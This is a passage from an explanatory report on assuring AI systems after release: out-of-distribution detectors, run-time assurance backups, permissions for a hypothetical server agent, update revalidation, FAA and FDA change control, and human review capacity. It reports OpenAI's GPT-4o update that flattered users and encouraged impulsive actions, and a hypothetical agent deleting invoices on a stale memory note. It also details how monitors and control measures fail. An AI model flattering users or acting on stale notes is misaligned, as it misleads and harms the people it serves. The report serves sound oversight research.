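| The hardest earlier collection (IN1k-OOD) | 48.2% |
| The new collection (Fi-ImageNet-1k) | 65.0% |

The new collection is deliberately difficult, consisting of 655 images that people had wrongly assigned to one of the known classes, such as a small striped fish labelled as an electric ray. The earlier collections, apart from NINCO, may contain some familiar objects, which would make the detectors look worse than they are. But choosing the best detector separately for each collection makes the detectors look better than they would in practice, because a developer has to choose one before knowing which inputs will appear.

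Rozumnyi and colleagues also tried models that compare images with written names. They added names of objects outside the known classes and flagged any image that matched one. With the best list a developer could have compiled in practice, the model missed 51.2% of the new images. With the correct names of the unfamiliar objects, the same model missed only 6.0%, so it could recognise the objects well enough but depended on someone listing them first.

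Other results from 2026 vary just as widely. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports that its own detector missed 60.90% of NINCO images but 18.17% of images of textures, which look much less like the training data. A detector in *Vision Also You Need* (2026) missed an average of 4.33% of images that were very different from the training data. But dissimilar images are not always easier to detect. For a classifier with ten classes in *AOE* (2026), a simple confidence score missed 48.17% of similar images and 31.72% of dissimilar ones. For a classifier with a hundred classes, it missed 54.80% of similar images and 58.70% of dissimilar ones.

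Published figures can also be too high because developers often fit a detector on some images from an unfamiliar collection and test it on others from the same collection. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, instead left out a whole collection at a time. They compared the AUROC of a formula fitted to the network's features with that of a formula that used no unfamiliar data at all:

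| Classifier's training data | Fitted, same collection | Fitted, new collection | No unfamiliar data used |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 98.91% | 91.65% | 89.13% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.51% | 74.70% | 80.84% |

The fitted detector had mostly learned to recognise the collection it was fitted to. On CIFAR-100, it did worse on a new collection than the unfitted formula. Lee and Kang found no such problem when developers used a validation collection only to choose a single constant.

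A detector's performance also depends on how developers trained the network. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of one network design, each trained with a different method. The pairing of detector and training method accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, and no detector was best for every version. On average, training methods that raised accuracy above the standard level slightly reduced detection. A validator therefore has to test the detector with the exact model it will monitor.

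### Looking new and being wrong

An unfamiliar input doesn't always cause a mistake. If someone renames a machine, its alerts will look new to the server agent, but the right response stays the same. The agent can also make a mistake on a familiar input, such as deleting the wrong files after an ordinary disk alert.

Krumpl and colleagues measured how well detectors separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones, and how well the same scores separate a network's correct answers from its mistakes on familiar images. Three of the detectors show how far these abilities can diverge. The figures are AUROC:

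| Detector | Unfamiliar images against correctly classified ones | Unfamiliar images against misclassified ones | Correct answers against mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 90.72% | 67.70% | 84.75% |
| Distance to the nearest training examples | 89.13% | 83.96% | 63.15% |
| GRAM, which compares statistics from many layers | 89.67% | 89.66% | 50.03% |

GRAM is good at detecting unfamiliar images but no better than chance at predicting mistakes on familiar ones. Low confidence predicts mistakes fairly well, but it often fails to separate familiar images that the network got wrong from unfamiliar ones. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) found a similar split in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*. Simple probability scores were best at catching misclassifications in both network designs they studied, while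 the best score for detecting unfamiliar images depended on the network and on how much those images differed from familiar ones.

The validator should therefore test a detector for its specific purpose. If it is meant to enforce the operating domain, she can measure how many inputs from outside the domain it flags. If it is meant to prevent harm, she needs to count the harmful actions the system takes on inputs the detector accepts. The server agent probably needs both kinds of detector.

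### When detection can be learned

Some researchers have asked whether any method could guarantee good detection. In their usual setup, the method receives only familiar examples and must produce a rule that also works on unfamiliar inputs. Detection is "learnable" for a set of possible situations if, given enough examples, a single method can get as close as desired to the best possible error rate in every one of them.

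*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that no method of learning from familiar examples alone can reliably get close to the lowest possible error rate if familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap in arbitrary ways. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers spread evenly from 0 to 10, and half of all inputs in use are unfamiliar. The unfamiliar inputs might all lie between 0 and 1, or they might all lie between 9 and 10. A learner that knew which was true could flag that range and be wrong on only 5% of inputs. But the training examples are all familiar, so they look the same in both cases. Flagging both ranges doubles the error rate to 10%, and more familiar examples don't help.

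Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. For example, if the training examples include 4.1 and 4.3, an unfamiliar input could lie at 4.2.

A detector can learn to recognise unfamiliar inputs if they are known to differ from all familiar ones by some minimum distance. If every unfamiliar input lies more than 1 unit from every familiar one, the detector can accept anything within 1 unit of a training example and flag the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as examples accumulate. If the familiar inputs also lie within a range of known size, the developer can calculate in advance how many examples are enough. For a single sensor with a range of 100 units, 10,000 examples keep the average false-alarm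 rate below 0.4%. This follows from dividing the range into 100 intervals of 1 unit, because any example covers the whole interval it falls in. But ten such sensors have $10^{20}$ combinations of intervals, far too many to cover.

Garov and Chaudhuri also prove a "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no number of examples fixed in advance can guarantee good detection if the possible situations are varied enough. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) shows that a detector that reduces every input to one number can produce exactly the same spread of scores for quite different sources of input. For example, a monitor that only counted alerts per minute would miss a new kind of fault that produced alerts at the usual rate.

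These theorems concern guarantees across many possible situations, so they don't imply that a particular detector will fail. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data have helpful properties, such as a gap. But a validator who wants a guarantee has to assume something about the unfamiliar inputs and should state that assumption in the claim. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

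### Why most alarms are false

Like the language-model grader, even an excellent detector raises mostly false alarms when the cases it looks for are rare. Suppose 20 of the server agent's 20,000 daily inputs are unfamiliar. A detector finds 95% of them and falsely flags 5% of the rest:

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Familiar | 999 | 18,981 | 19,980 |
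| Total | 1,018 | 18,982 | 20,000 |

Only 19 of the 1,018 alarms are real, or 1.9%. At 90 seconds each, checking them all takes about 25 hours a day.

Finding more of the unfamiliar inputs would hardly change this, because there are only 20 to find. The developer has to reduce the false alarms, but raising the threshold usually means missing more unfamiliar inputs. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow bell curves of equal width, this detector has an AUROC of about 99%, higher than most of the figures above. For half its alarms to be real, the developer would still have to raise the threshold until the detector found only about 10 of the 20 unfamiliar inputs, with 10 false alarms. Checking those alarms would take half an hour a day.

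The share of real alarms also depends on how many inputs are unfamiliar that day. If a major outage made 2,000 of the 20,000 inputs unfamiliar, the original detector would raise 1,900 true alarms and 900 false ones. Most alarms would then be real, but checking all 2,800 would take 70 hours.

### Run-time assurance

The cost of an alarm depends on what happens next. An automatic response avoids the 25 hours of checking, but it has to be safe. Run-time assurance is a way of arranging such a response. Engineers let a controller that they don't fully trust operate for as long as a simpler, verified backup could still take over safely. A common version, called the Simplex architecture, works like this:

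1. The learned controller proposes an action.
2. A monitor measures the state of the system and its surroundings, preferably with its own sensors.
3. A switching rule calculates whether the backup could still keep the system safe after the worst result the proposed action could have.
4. If it could, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the backup takes control.

Engineers can define the switching rule using a set $R$ of recoverable states, those from which the backup can always keep the system safe. The rule allows an action only if every state it could lead to is in $R$. If the system starts in $R$, every permitted action keeps it there, so the backup can take over at any point. As with Bloomfield and Rushby's guards, engineers don't have to understand the learned controller's weights, but they must verify the monitor, the switching rule and the backup.

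### A braking example

Suppose a learned controller is driving a car at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The backup brakes in a straight line, and engineers have verified that it slows the car by at least 5 metres per second every second on a wet road. The stopping distance is

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{20^2}{2 \times 5} = 40 \text{ metres}$$

Switching at 40 metres would be too late. If the monitor checks the distance every 0.1 seconds and the brakes take 0.4 seconds to respond, the car could travel another 10 metres before it begins to slow. It would then hit the obstacle at 10 metres per second.

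The rule must also allow for the worst the learned controller could do in that half second. If the car can accelerate by 2 metres per second every second, it could travel 10.25 metres and reach 21 metres per second. It would then need $21^2/10 = 44.1$ metres to stop. If the distance sensor can be wrong by up to 2 metres, the backup must take over once the measured distance falls to about 56.4 metres.

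The rule works for any obstacle the sensor detects, whether it is a parked lorry or something absent from the training data. The monitor measures a distance, so it doesn't have to determine whether the scene is new. Where engineers can define danger this directly, they avoid much of the difficulty of detecting unfamiliar inputs.

### Examples from aircraft

In 2014, the US Air Force began fitting its F-16 fighters with an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. Here the untrusted controller is the pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious. The system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored terrain map. If a crash is about to happen, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity. It waits until the last moment because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose.

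The switching rule has to allow for the height an aircraft loses while recovering, which a rough calculation can estimate. If an aircraft is diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second, a pull-up at five times gravity curves its path with a net acceleration of about 40 metres per second squared, giving a circle with a radius of $200^2/40 = 1{,}000$ metres. The aircraft loses $1{,}000 \times (1 - \cos 30^\circ) \approx 134$ metres of height before it levels out. It also loses 100 metres for every second it spends rolling upright, so two seconds of rolling would lose more height than the pull-up.

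Pulling up is a fairly simple backup, but others need a lot of work to make safe. Farrell and colleagues describe a drone that inspects underground mines, where there is no GPS. If the drone loses its signal, it has to retrace its path and land. On the way back, it could still hit the walls or equipment and, in the worst case, cause a fire or an explosion, so the engineers analysed the hazards of the return flight and tested it in a laboratory and in simulation.

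### When the backup cannot help

Run-time assurance fails if the monitor can't sense the danger. In the braking example, the sensor has to detect the obstacle at about 56 metres. If it can only detect a person in dark clothing at 40 metres, the car must drive at no more than about 16 metres per second. A monitor that shares a camera with the learned controller may miss whatever the controller misses. Similarly, a stored terrain map doesn't show a crane that someone put up last week.

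A safe action also has to exist. If the car reaches ice and the brakes can slow it by only 1 metre per second every second, it needs 200 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. Switching at 56 metres would then be too late. The monitor would have to detect the ice early enough for the car to slow down before reaching it, so the operating domain still matters. The backup also needs its own proof. The ACAS Xu prototype networks, for example, would be unsuitable as a backup because searches found collisions even when the aircraft obeyed every advisory.

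Stopping isn't always safe either. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a Waymo car that stops to wait for advice can block an ambulance. Handing control to a person is also risky. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues warn in *Assured Autonomy* (2020) that coordination between a system and its operator can introduce new failures with serious consequences.

### Backups for a software agent

The server agent has no equivalent of braking, because its work is too varied for one simple program to take over and no formula describes all its recoverable states. Its owner can instead combine restricted permissions, reversible actions and refusal.

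Restricted permissions prevent some harm even when unfamiliar inputs go undetected. If the agent has no permission to change its own access rights, it can't do so even when it badly misunderstands an alert. The operating system or another program outside the agent has to enforce the restriction, because the agent might misinterpret an instruction too. Permissions also need to cover combinations of actions. Restarting one web server may be harmless, but restarting all fifty at once would cause an outage, so a separate program could limit the agent to two at a time.

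Reversible actions come closest to keeping the system in a recoverable state. Instead of deleting a file, the agent can move it to a holding area for seven days. If each of its 400 daily deletions involved 2 GB, the holding area would need 5.6 TB. It would also have to be on a different disk, since the deletions are meant to free space on a full one. Someone has to notice a mistake within the seven days, and restoring a file doesn't undo the harm to a customer who needed it sooner.

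Outside the domain, the agent's claim requires it to refuse, which means doing nothing and paging an engineer. Suppose a disk has 60 GB free and is filling at 4 GB a minute, and an engineer needs up to 11 minutes after being paged to fix the problem. Refusal is safe only while at least 44 GB remain free, so the agent has four minutes to try its own solution before it must page someone. The calculation is the same as for the brakes, with free space in place of distance. If the engineer needed 20 minutes, refusal would already be too late, and the owner would need an automatic response, such as adding reserve storage.

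These measures also change the consequences of a false alarm. If the agent took no action on flagged inputs, it would leave 999 ordinary tasks undone each day. The owner could instead limit it to reversible actions on those inputs and have it page an engineer when none was available. The detector would still miss one unfamiliar input a day, so the restrictions that prevent the worst harm have to apply to every action.

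Some actions can't be made reversible. The agent can't retrieve a customer's data after sending it to another company, or take back a publicly posted password after someone has copied it. The owner can withhold permission for such actions or require a person to approve each one.

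## Revalidating a system that changes after release

Replacing the server agent's weights doesn't loosen the restrictions on its permissions, because another program enforces them. But the claim about the agent is for version 1 with its weights frozen, and a record of harmless actions by version 1 is direct evidence only about that version. Aircraft certification relies on the same principle. *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, a mid-2000s NASA survey by Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues, explains that certified software has to behave in service as it did in testing.

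When a programmer changes one rule in the disk program, an engineer can see which readings the change affects and rerun the tests for those readings. Retraining a neural network can change every weight, so an engineer can't assume that any part of its behaviour has stayed the same.

### What changes, and which evidence survives

After retraining, the old version's failure rate no longer applies directly to the new one. The test cases can be reused, as can people's verdicts on particular actions in particular situations. Evidence about anything outside the network also still holds, such as a proof that a guard blocks the deletion of a customer's only copy of their data.

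If the agent learns in use, it may change too quickly for any one version to be tested. Validators then need evidence about the learning process, such as how far one incident can shift the agent's behaviour. They can keep their evidence about the guards as long as the agent can't modify those guards.

An agent with frozen weights can still change if it stores notes about its experience. Suppose the server agent empties a folder called "exports" during a disk alert, nothing goes wrong, and it records that the folder is safe to delete. Months later, the sales team starts keeping invoices there, and the agent follows its note and deletes them. Tests that start with an empty memory only show how the agent behaves when it is first released. To check its later behavior, testers can save copies of its memory after one, three and six months and run the same cases with each copy. They can also plant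 a false note and count how often the agent acts on it.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, in some cases, the information ChatGPT's memory stored about a user worsened its sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. OpenAI had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly.

Developers can also give the same model new tools or instructions. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists several parts of a medical device besides its model that can change, including its prompts, information retrieval, guardrails and user interface. If the server agent gains a tool for enlarging disks, old tests of how well it reads logs may still be useful, but tests of its response to full disks are out of date. A new instruction such as "avoid paging people at night" could affect almost any decision, so developers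 could safely reuse little of the earlier evidence about the agent's choices.

Finally, the world can change while the system stays the same. If only the mix of work changes, the failure rates for each kind of work still apply. The invoices are a harder case because the right response to the same alert has changed, so the old verdicts on emptying that folder are now wrong.

### Why weekly updates outrun the test

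The zero-failure rule requires 300,000 harmless actions, or 15 days of work, to support the claim about the server agent. If the developers update the agent every week, each version takes only 140,000 actions before the next one replaces it, too few to support the claim on their own. A week without a harmful action rules out only failure rates above about one in 47,000, roughly twice the owner's limit.

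Adding together the records of successive versions gives the owner little evidence about the version now running. Suppose two versions each complete a week without causing harm, and a third does the same for its first day. Together they have taken 300,000 actions. But even if the third version harms something once in 10,000 actions, ten times the limit, it has about a 14% chance of a harmless first day.

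Earlier versions can still give the validator a reason for confidence. If she is already 90% sure that the new version's failure rate is no higher than one in a million, the cautious Bayesian method requires just over four days of harmless actions, so a weekly schedule would work. If she is only 50% sure, it requires more than 16 days. Her confidence therefore has to rest on evidence that the new version behaves like the old ones.

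### Replaying old situations

The owner can get such evidence by replaying the log. Suppose version 5 has passed the full test, and people have judged all 300,000 of its actions harmless. The owner gives version 6 the same 300,000 situations, without letting its choices take effect, and it makes the same choice in 99% of them. The verdicts on those 297,000 choices still apply because neither the situation nor the action has changed, so people need to judge only the other 3,000. At 90 seconds each, that takes 75 hours instead of 7,500. If they find no harmful choices, version 6 has as good a record on these situations as version 5.

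This reasoning depends on several conditions:

- The log contains everything the agent could see when it made each decision.
- The developers didn't train version 6 on these situations or repeatedly adjust it until it passed.
- The situations still represent the agent's current work, and the same actions are still right.
- People can judge an action that nobody carried out, which may take longer than 90 seconds.

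If version 6 makes a different choice early in a long incident, its next decision depends on a situation that the log doesn't contain. Suppose each incident takes 50 actions and the versions differ independently on 1% of them. Then at least one difference occurs in $1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39\%$ of incidents. The owner needs a simulator or a live trial to see how those incidents would have continued.

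Instead of using a log, the owner can run the new version beside the old one on live alerts and record its choices without acting on them. This is called shadow deployment. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* lists it among the methods the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is considering for testing medical devices. Shadow deployment tests the new version on new situations, but like a log, it can't show what would have happened if the owner had acted on the choices that differ from the old version's.

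### A procedure for each update

For the server agent, the owner could follow these steps:

1. Record the version. The record should cover the weights, instructions, tools, permissions and stored memory, and every entry in the action log should include the version's number. An engineer can then tell which version caused a problem.
2. Repeat the fixed tests and compare the results case by case. If the old version passed 950 of 1,000 cases and the new one passes 960, the new version may have fixed 35 failures and introduced 25. The total would hide those 25 cases.
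3. Add tests for what changed. A disk-enlarging tool needs cases where enlarging the disk is right, where it is wrong, and where the agent should first delete temporary files. If the update combines several changes, these tests have to run on the combination.
4. Release the update to a small share of users or, here, of servers. If the new version handles 5% of the work, it takes 1,000 actions a day. A failure rate of one in 1,000 would have a 95% chance of showing up within three days. At the owner's limit of one in 100,000, the same chance would take 300 days, so a small release mainly catches large faults.
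5. Monitor for drift, meaning a gradual change in the system's inputs, actions or results.
6. Keep a way back. The owner needs a copy of the old memory as well as the old weights, because otherwise the restored version would read the new version's notes. Restoring the old version doesn't undo what the new one did, so the seven-day holding area for deleted files is still needed.

### What a drift monitor can detect

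The number of harmful actions is the most relevant figure to monitor, but it responds slowly. At the owner's limit, the agent takes about six harmful actions in 30 days. If that rate doubled to about 12, an alarm set to go off at 12 or more would miss the change in nearly half of all 30-day periods, even if people noticed every harmful action.

Monitors therefore usually also track a more frequent event, such as deletions. The agent normally makes 400 deletions a day, and if its actions were independent, chance would typically move that number by about 20. An alarm set at 460 would then go off by mistake roughly once every two years. In practice, the actions in an incident are related, so the daily count varies more. The owner should therefore base the threshold on the variation in past records.

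The monitor also needs a fixed reference. If deletions rose by 1% a week from 400 a day, the agent would be making about 670 a day after a year, but a monitor that compared each week with the one before would detect almost no change. Comparing each week with the period in which the validator tested the agent would reveal the increase. Neither comparison would help if the agent kept making 400 deletions a day but began choosing the wrong files. Finding that drift requires someone to judge a sample of the deletions.

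### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a model used in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday, OpenAI could see the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the problem and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

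The update had passed OpenAI's checks. Its results on fixed sets of test questions were generally good, and in a comparison with the existing model, the small number of users given the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't specifically report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the positive measurements and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

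OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests required for release measured it, so repeating those tests more carefully would have changed little. The update had also introduced a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI judged its trials with users partly by the same kind of rating. If users sometimes reward flattery, both the training and the trials would favour a model that flatters them.

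OpenAI also found that evidence about individual changes didn't hold when the changes were combined. The update included changes that drew on user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI has since said it will treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression. It doesn't report how often such impressions proved unfounded, so the case doesn't show that every uneasy tester should stop a release. But testers can often turn an impression into a measurement. Here they could have asked the model each factual question twice, with the user favouring opposite answers, and counted how often it agreed with both.

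### Early work on controllers that learn in flight

OpenAI could test the updated version of ChatGPT before releasing it. NASA's researchers wanted aircraft controllers that would keep learning in flight, so that a plane with a damaged wing could find a way to fly with its remaining control surfaces. Jacklin and colleagues write that engineers would have to show that the learning settles on an answer, does so quickly enough, and remains stable.

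These aims can conflict. In its simplest form, the controller corrects an estimate $w$ at each step by a multiple $K$ of its error $e$:

$$w_{i+1} = w_i + K e_i$$

If the error is the true value minus the estimate, each step multiplies it by $1-K$. With $K = 0.1$, 35% of the original error remains after ten steps, which might be too slow for a falling aircraft. With $K = 0.5$, 0.1% remains. With $K = 2.5$, each correction overshoots so far that the error grows to 58 times its original size after ten steps.

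Good performance can also interfere with the controller's learning. When the aircraft flies steadily, the controller hardly changes its commands, and most of the variation in the sensor readings is noise. Jacklin and colleagues warn that the controller may then learn from the noise and lose what it had learned about how the aircraft responds. Engineers can switch the learning off then or add small disturbances to the commands, but both fixes are hard to verify. NASA also developed a monitor that estimates the uncertainty in a network's outputs and can stop or restart its learning. The monitor can't detect whether the network has settled on the best solution or only on one that is better than similar ones.

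In *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems*, Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues combined two monitors for NASA's experimental flight controller. One detects unfamiliar data. The other calculates a quantity that is zero at the correct solution, positive elsewhere, and never increases while the learning is stable. In the example above, $e^2$ can serve as this quantity. With $K = 0.5$, it falls to a quarter of its previous value at each step, but with $K = 2.5$ it more than doubles, which would trigger an alarm.

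The researchers fitted the first monitor to 40 seconds of normal flight in an F-15 simulator. They then simulated two failures, a jammed tail surface and the loss of half of one aileron (a control surface on the wing). The monitor's scores peaked after each failure began, but two simulated failures are only weak evidence that it would work in general. Detecting unfamiliar data also doesn't determine how the controller should respond. It should learn from real damage but ignore a broken sensor, and both produce unfamiliar readings.

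Jacklin and colleagues point out that some aircraft don't need continual learning. Engineers can prepare several sets of control settings in advance, test each set, and have the computer switch between them as speed and altitude change. This works less well in conditions that nobody anticipated, such as unusual damage.

### Learned and learning AI under the FAA

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* applies the distinction between "learned" (frozen) and "learning" AI to updates. The developer of a learned system may collect data from flights and train an improved version, but has to assure the safety of each version before deploying it. The FAA accepts that this limits how often developers can release updates, and wants methods that scale the work to the revision.

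Nobody can approve each version of a learning system separately, so assurance has to cover the learning process or take place while the system operates. The FAA regards this as a research topic and suggests it may require new rules, for instance on active monitoring or repeated certification. Learned AI, which stays fixed in operation, also needs monitoring because flight conditions can move outside the range its developer considered.

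### The FDA's change control plans

In medicine, the FDA has traditionally judged a device at one point in time and expected it to stay largely the same. According to Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), manufacturers generally have to make a new submission when they change a device. A 2022 law allows an exception for changes that the FDA has approved in advance as part of a "predetermined change control plan". FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) sets out three parts:

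- a description of the planned changes
- the protocol by which the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them
- an assessment of their likely effects

Healthcare Dive describes one of the FDA's examples, software that warns intensive-care staff when a patient becomes unstable. Under a plan, the manufacturer could retrain the software to raise fewer false alarms if tests showed that it still detected at least as many real emergencies. The manufacturer would need a new submission to make it predict emergencies before they began, because the software would be doing a different job. A plan could also allow a skin-lesion program for doctors to work with more types of camera, but it could not allow the manufacturer to offer the program directly to patients.

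Both regulators expect developers to test a new version. The main difference is that the FDA can review the method once and let the manufacturer apply it to later versions. This makes frequent updates easier and commits the manufacturer to its criteria before it sees the results. It helps only with anticipated changes. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) counts 86 AI devices that the FDA authorised in that quarter, and the records for 12 of them mention a change control plan.

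A plan can also include automatic changes, or changes that differ between hospitals or patients, so it could in principle cover a device that adapts in use. But in November 2024, FDA official Jessica Paulsen said the agency had not authorised any adaptive AI device. It is unclear whether this is still true. The Congressional Research Service's June 2026 overview counts about 1,450 authorised AI devices but doesn't discuss whether any of them adapt in use. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI doesn't settle the question either, because it leaves out the agency's earlier distinction between "locked" and "adaptive" algorithms, as Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026) points out.

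### Licensing a system in stages

A regulator could also approve a system for easy work first and extend the approval as evidence accumulates. Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016) proposed this for the US military in *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation. They compared the approval to a driving licence, which allows certain vehicles and uses but not others.

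Their example is a drone that plans its own reconnaissance flights and struggles most with strong winds and tall obstacles. Its first licence might allow flights only in light winds over flat ground. Later licences could add stronger winds or obstacles, but not both together, and only the last would cover general use. Similarly, the server agent could begin with restarts, then move data, and delete files only after a separate test.

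For a system that learns in use, Tate and colleagues propose new tests at intervals, or whenever a monitor finds that the system's decisions increasingly depart from the required behaviour. The results could extend or narrow the system's licence. If they narrow it, the operator may be able to reset the system to its state when it first entered service. It is difficult to decide how much to retest after each change. Tate and colleagues wanted a theory of how evidence about parts of a system combines, which would reduce repeated work. They concluded that existing methods were not yet good enough to justify deploying autonomous systems that learn.

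In a 2026 discussion paper, the FDA is considering assessing generative AI devices in a way loosely modelled on how doctors qualify (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). It would test the finished device that patients or doctors use, including its instructions and other settings, and not just the underlying model. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a possible trade-off in which the FDA would accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for stronger monitoring, re-evaluation and control of changes afterwards. The proposal is open for comment until 19 October 2026.

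A driving examiner can infer a lot about a person from a short test because people who can steer and read signs usually share many other abilities, such as recognising a child in an unusual costume. A learning system might pass the same test without those abilities, which weakens the comparison with human licences. The FAA's roadmap similarly warns against treating AI as a person because AI malfunctions in different ways. Restricting the first licence to easy conditions is still sensible, but each extension needs tests for the kinds of failure particular to the system. Monitoring after release can find failures that those tests missed, though some users will already have encountered them.

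## Calculating how many people supervision needs

Monitoring finds a failure only after it has happened. A person who has to approve each action can prevent failures, and the server agent's owner can calculate how many people this approval would take.

### Approving every action

The agent takes 20,000 actions a day, and a person needs 90 seconds to judge one carefully:

$$20{,}000 \times 90 \text{ seconds} = 1{,}800{,}000 \text{ seconds} = 500 \text{ hours a day}$$

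A reviewer with six productive hours a day can judge 240 actions, so the owner needs 84 reviewers every day. The servers also run at weekends, so if each reviewer works five days a week, the owner has to employ 117 of them, before allowing for holidays and illness.

The number of reviewers needed grows in proportion to the number of actions the agent takes, so an agent that took 40,000 actions a day would need 167 reviewers. If the owner asked them to judge each action in nine seconds, nine reviewers would be enough, but people who hurry may miss more of the harmful actions.

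Full approval can still save labour if judging an action takes less time than doing the work. Suppose engineers would need three minutes per action to run the servers by hand. They would spend 1,000 hours a day on it, while reviewing all the agent's actions would take half that. A faster agent wouldn't save more labour, because the reviewers would still need 90 seconds per action.

Approval takes much less work when it is required only for a small class of risky actions. Two people can judge the agent's 400 daily deletions in 10 hours. This could be a good arrangement if deletions cause nearly all the harm, but it would not prevent a harmful restart.

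### A company whose output outgrew its reviewers

Software companies already face this problem. When a developer finishes a change to a program, she submits it as a "pull request", which a colleague normally reads before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one mid-sized company through 196,212 pull requests, from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI tools to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

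The researchers compared each developer's monthly output before and after she started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Comparing users with non-users would have been misleading, because developers chose when to start using the tools and the early adopters were already unusually productive.

By April 2026, the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The researchers' main estimate is that AI use multiplied a developer's output by about 1.46 and that company-wide changes caused the rest of the increase. They are more confident that AI increased output than they are about the size of the effect. Reviewers had to handle all the extra pull requests, whatever the cause.

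The company's total volume grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing grew to only 1.5 times. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

As the volume of pull requests tripled, the number with a human comment rose by about two-thirds, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved twice as many without comment as before. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

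Careful review also became slower. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of merged changes with a human comment took more than about 63 hours from the first edit. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall times recovered mainly because fewer changes went through this kind of review.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and developers who submitted AI-written changes did not submit disproportionately more bug fixes afterwards. He and colleagues take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures can miss defects and code that is hard to maintain. The company also had unlimited budgets for AI tools, so output may grow more slowly elsewhere. Its reviewers could not keep up with a threefold increase in output, even after the company recruited 50% more of them.

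### Supervision on request

People can instead wait to help a system until it needs attention. Robotics researchers call the number of robots that one person can handle this way "fan-out". Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from two quantities. The neglect time, $NT$, is how long a robot works acceptably without attention. The interaction time, $IT$, is how long a person then needs to get it going again.

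Each robot repeats a cycle of length $NT + IT$ and occupies the operator for $IT$ of it. It therefore takes up a share $IT/(NT+IT)$ of her time. The number of robots that would fill all her time is one divided by that share:

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{NT + IT}{IT} = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

If each robot works for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help, one operator can handle ten robots, a fan-out of ten. After helping the first, she spends a minute on each of the other nine, and the first needs her again just as she finishes. A driver can't neglect an ordinary car for more than a moment, so its fan-out is about one.

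The server agent acts about once every 4.3 seconds. At 90 seconds per request, approving every action would keep 21 people busy at any moment. If the agent asked about only one action in 100, it would send a request every 7.2 minutes while carrying on with its other work, and one person on duty could serve at most four such agents.

This saving depends on the agent asking about the harmful actions. The owner needs supervision to stop 99% of them, so even if people judged every request correctly, the 200 actions a day that the agent asked about would have to include nearly all of the 20 harmful ones.

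### Why real operators usually handle fewer

The fan-out formula assumes that no two robots ever need help at once. If the neglect and interaction times instead vary randomly around their averages of nine minutes and one minute, a standard queueing calculation shows that each of ten robots waits about two minutes for the operator, even though she is idle 17% of the time. Cutting the wait to about half a minute means giving her only five robots, which leaves her idle for more than half her shift.

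Interaction time also grows with the number of robots. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, divide it into four parts:

- checking all the robots and choosing which one to help
- recalling what that robot was doing
- working out a solution
- giving the command

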